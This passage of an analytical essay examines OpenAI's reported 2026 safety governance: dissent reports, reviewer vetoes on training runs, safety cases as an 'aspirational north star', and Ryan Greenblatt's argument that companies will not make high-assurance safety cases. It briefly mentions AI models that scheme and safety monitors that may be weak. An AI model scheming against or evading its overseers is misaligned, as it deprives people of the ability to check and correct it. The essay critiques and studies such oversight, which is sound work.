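The dissent report is the best idea here because it makes one person responsible for finding the strongest objection and requires the training team to answer it. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no such requirement. The individual vetoes also go further than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, but they apply only to training, and the chief executive still decides on releases under the Preparedness Framework. All the named reviewers work for OpenAI, and at least one is responsible for research that a veto would delay. OpenAI tries to counter this incentive to approve training by making leaders answerable for safety in their performance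 reviews.

The guidelines, as reported, don't say how much risk would be too much. Even if a dissenter showed that a training run was riskier than the team had claimed, each reviewer would have to decide alone whether that justified stopping it. OpenAI was putting the recommendations into practice internally and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

### An "aspirational north star"

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doesn't think it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of AI capability. Engineers can usually predict how a strengthened bridge will behave, but a more capable model may do things that nobody saw in the previous one, so evidence about the old model supports less of the safety case for the new one.

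This is more honest than calling OpenAI's existing documents a safety case, but it leaves a loophole. OpenAI says that structured documentation *should be required* before training continues, but that it would only *ideally* be a safety case. A team could therefore satisfy the requirement with a long description of its safeguards and no argument that they are sufficient.

Ryan Greenblatt had predicted something like this in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). He argued that if powerful AI arrived within a few years, companies probably wouldn't manage to make safety cases showing that the risk of an existential catastrophe was very low. They would have to protect their models from the most capable attackers and show that the models were not scheming, and both would be very hard in the time available. He also doubted that a company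 that couldn't make such a case would voluntarily stop while competitors carried on.

The events of 2026 support his first prediction. Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, had helped lead OpenAI's safety case programme since returning to the company in 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI had a Critical model that it considered ready for release, but it still described rigorous safety cases as something to work towards.

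His doubt about stopping looks too pessimistic in one respect, because OpenAI paused training twice without a government order. But the pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI ended the first without producing the kind of safety case he had in mind. They were closer to delays for repairs than to a refusal to continue until the company could show that the risk was very low.

One could reply to Greenblatt that a safety case can be useful long before it offers high assurance. Even a case with large, acknowledged uncertainties could expose a weak monitor or give a reviewer grounds for a veto. But as Greenblatt has warned, writing an argument for safety can encourage people to believe it. OpenAI's dissent report is an attempt to prevent that, though it will work only if employees feel free to write a harsh one. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues said that their dismissal had left former colleagues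 afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a way to deal with the competitive pressure that Greenblatt described. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, they want developers to agree on a series of capability limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each one. A company that stopped at a limit would know that its rivals had to stop there too. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to show to go past it.
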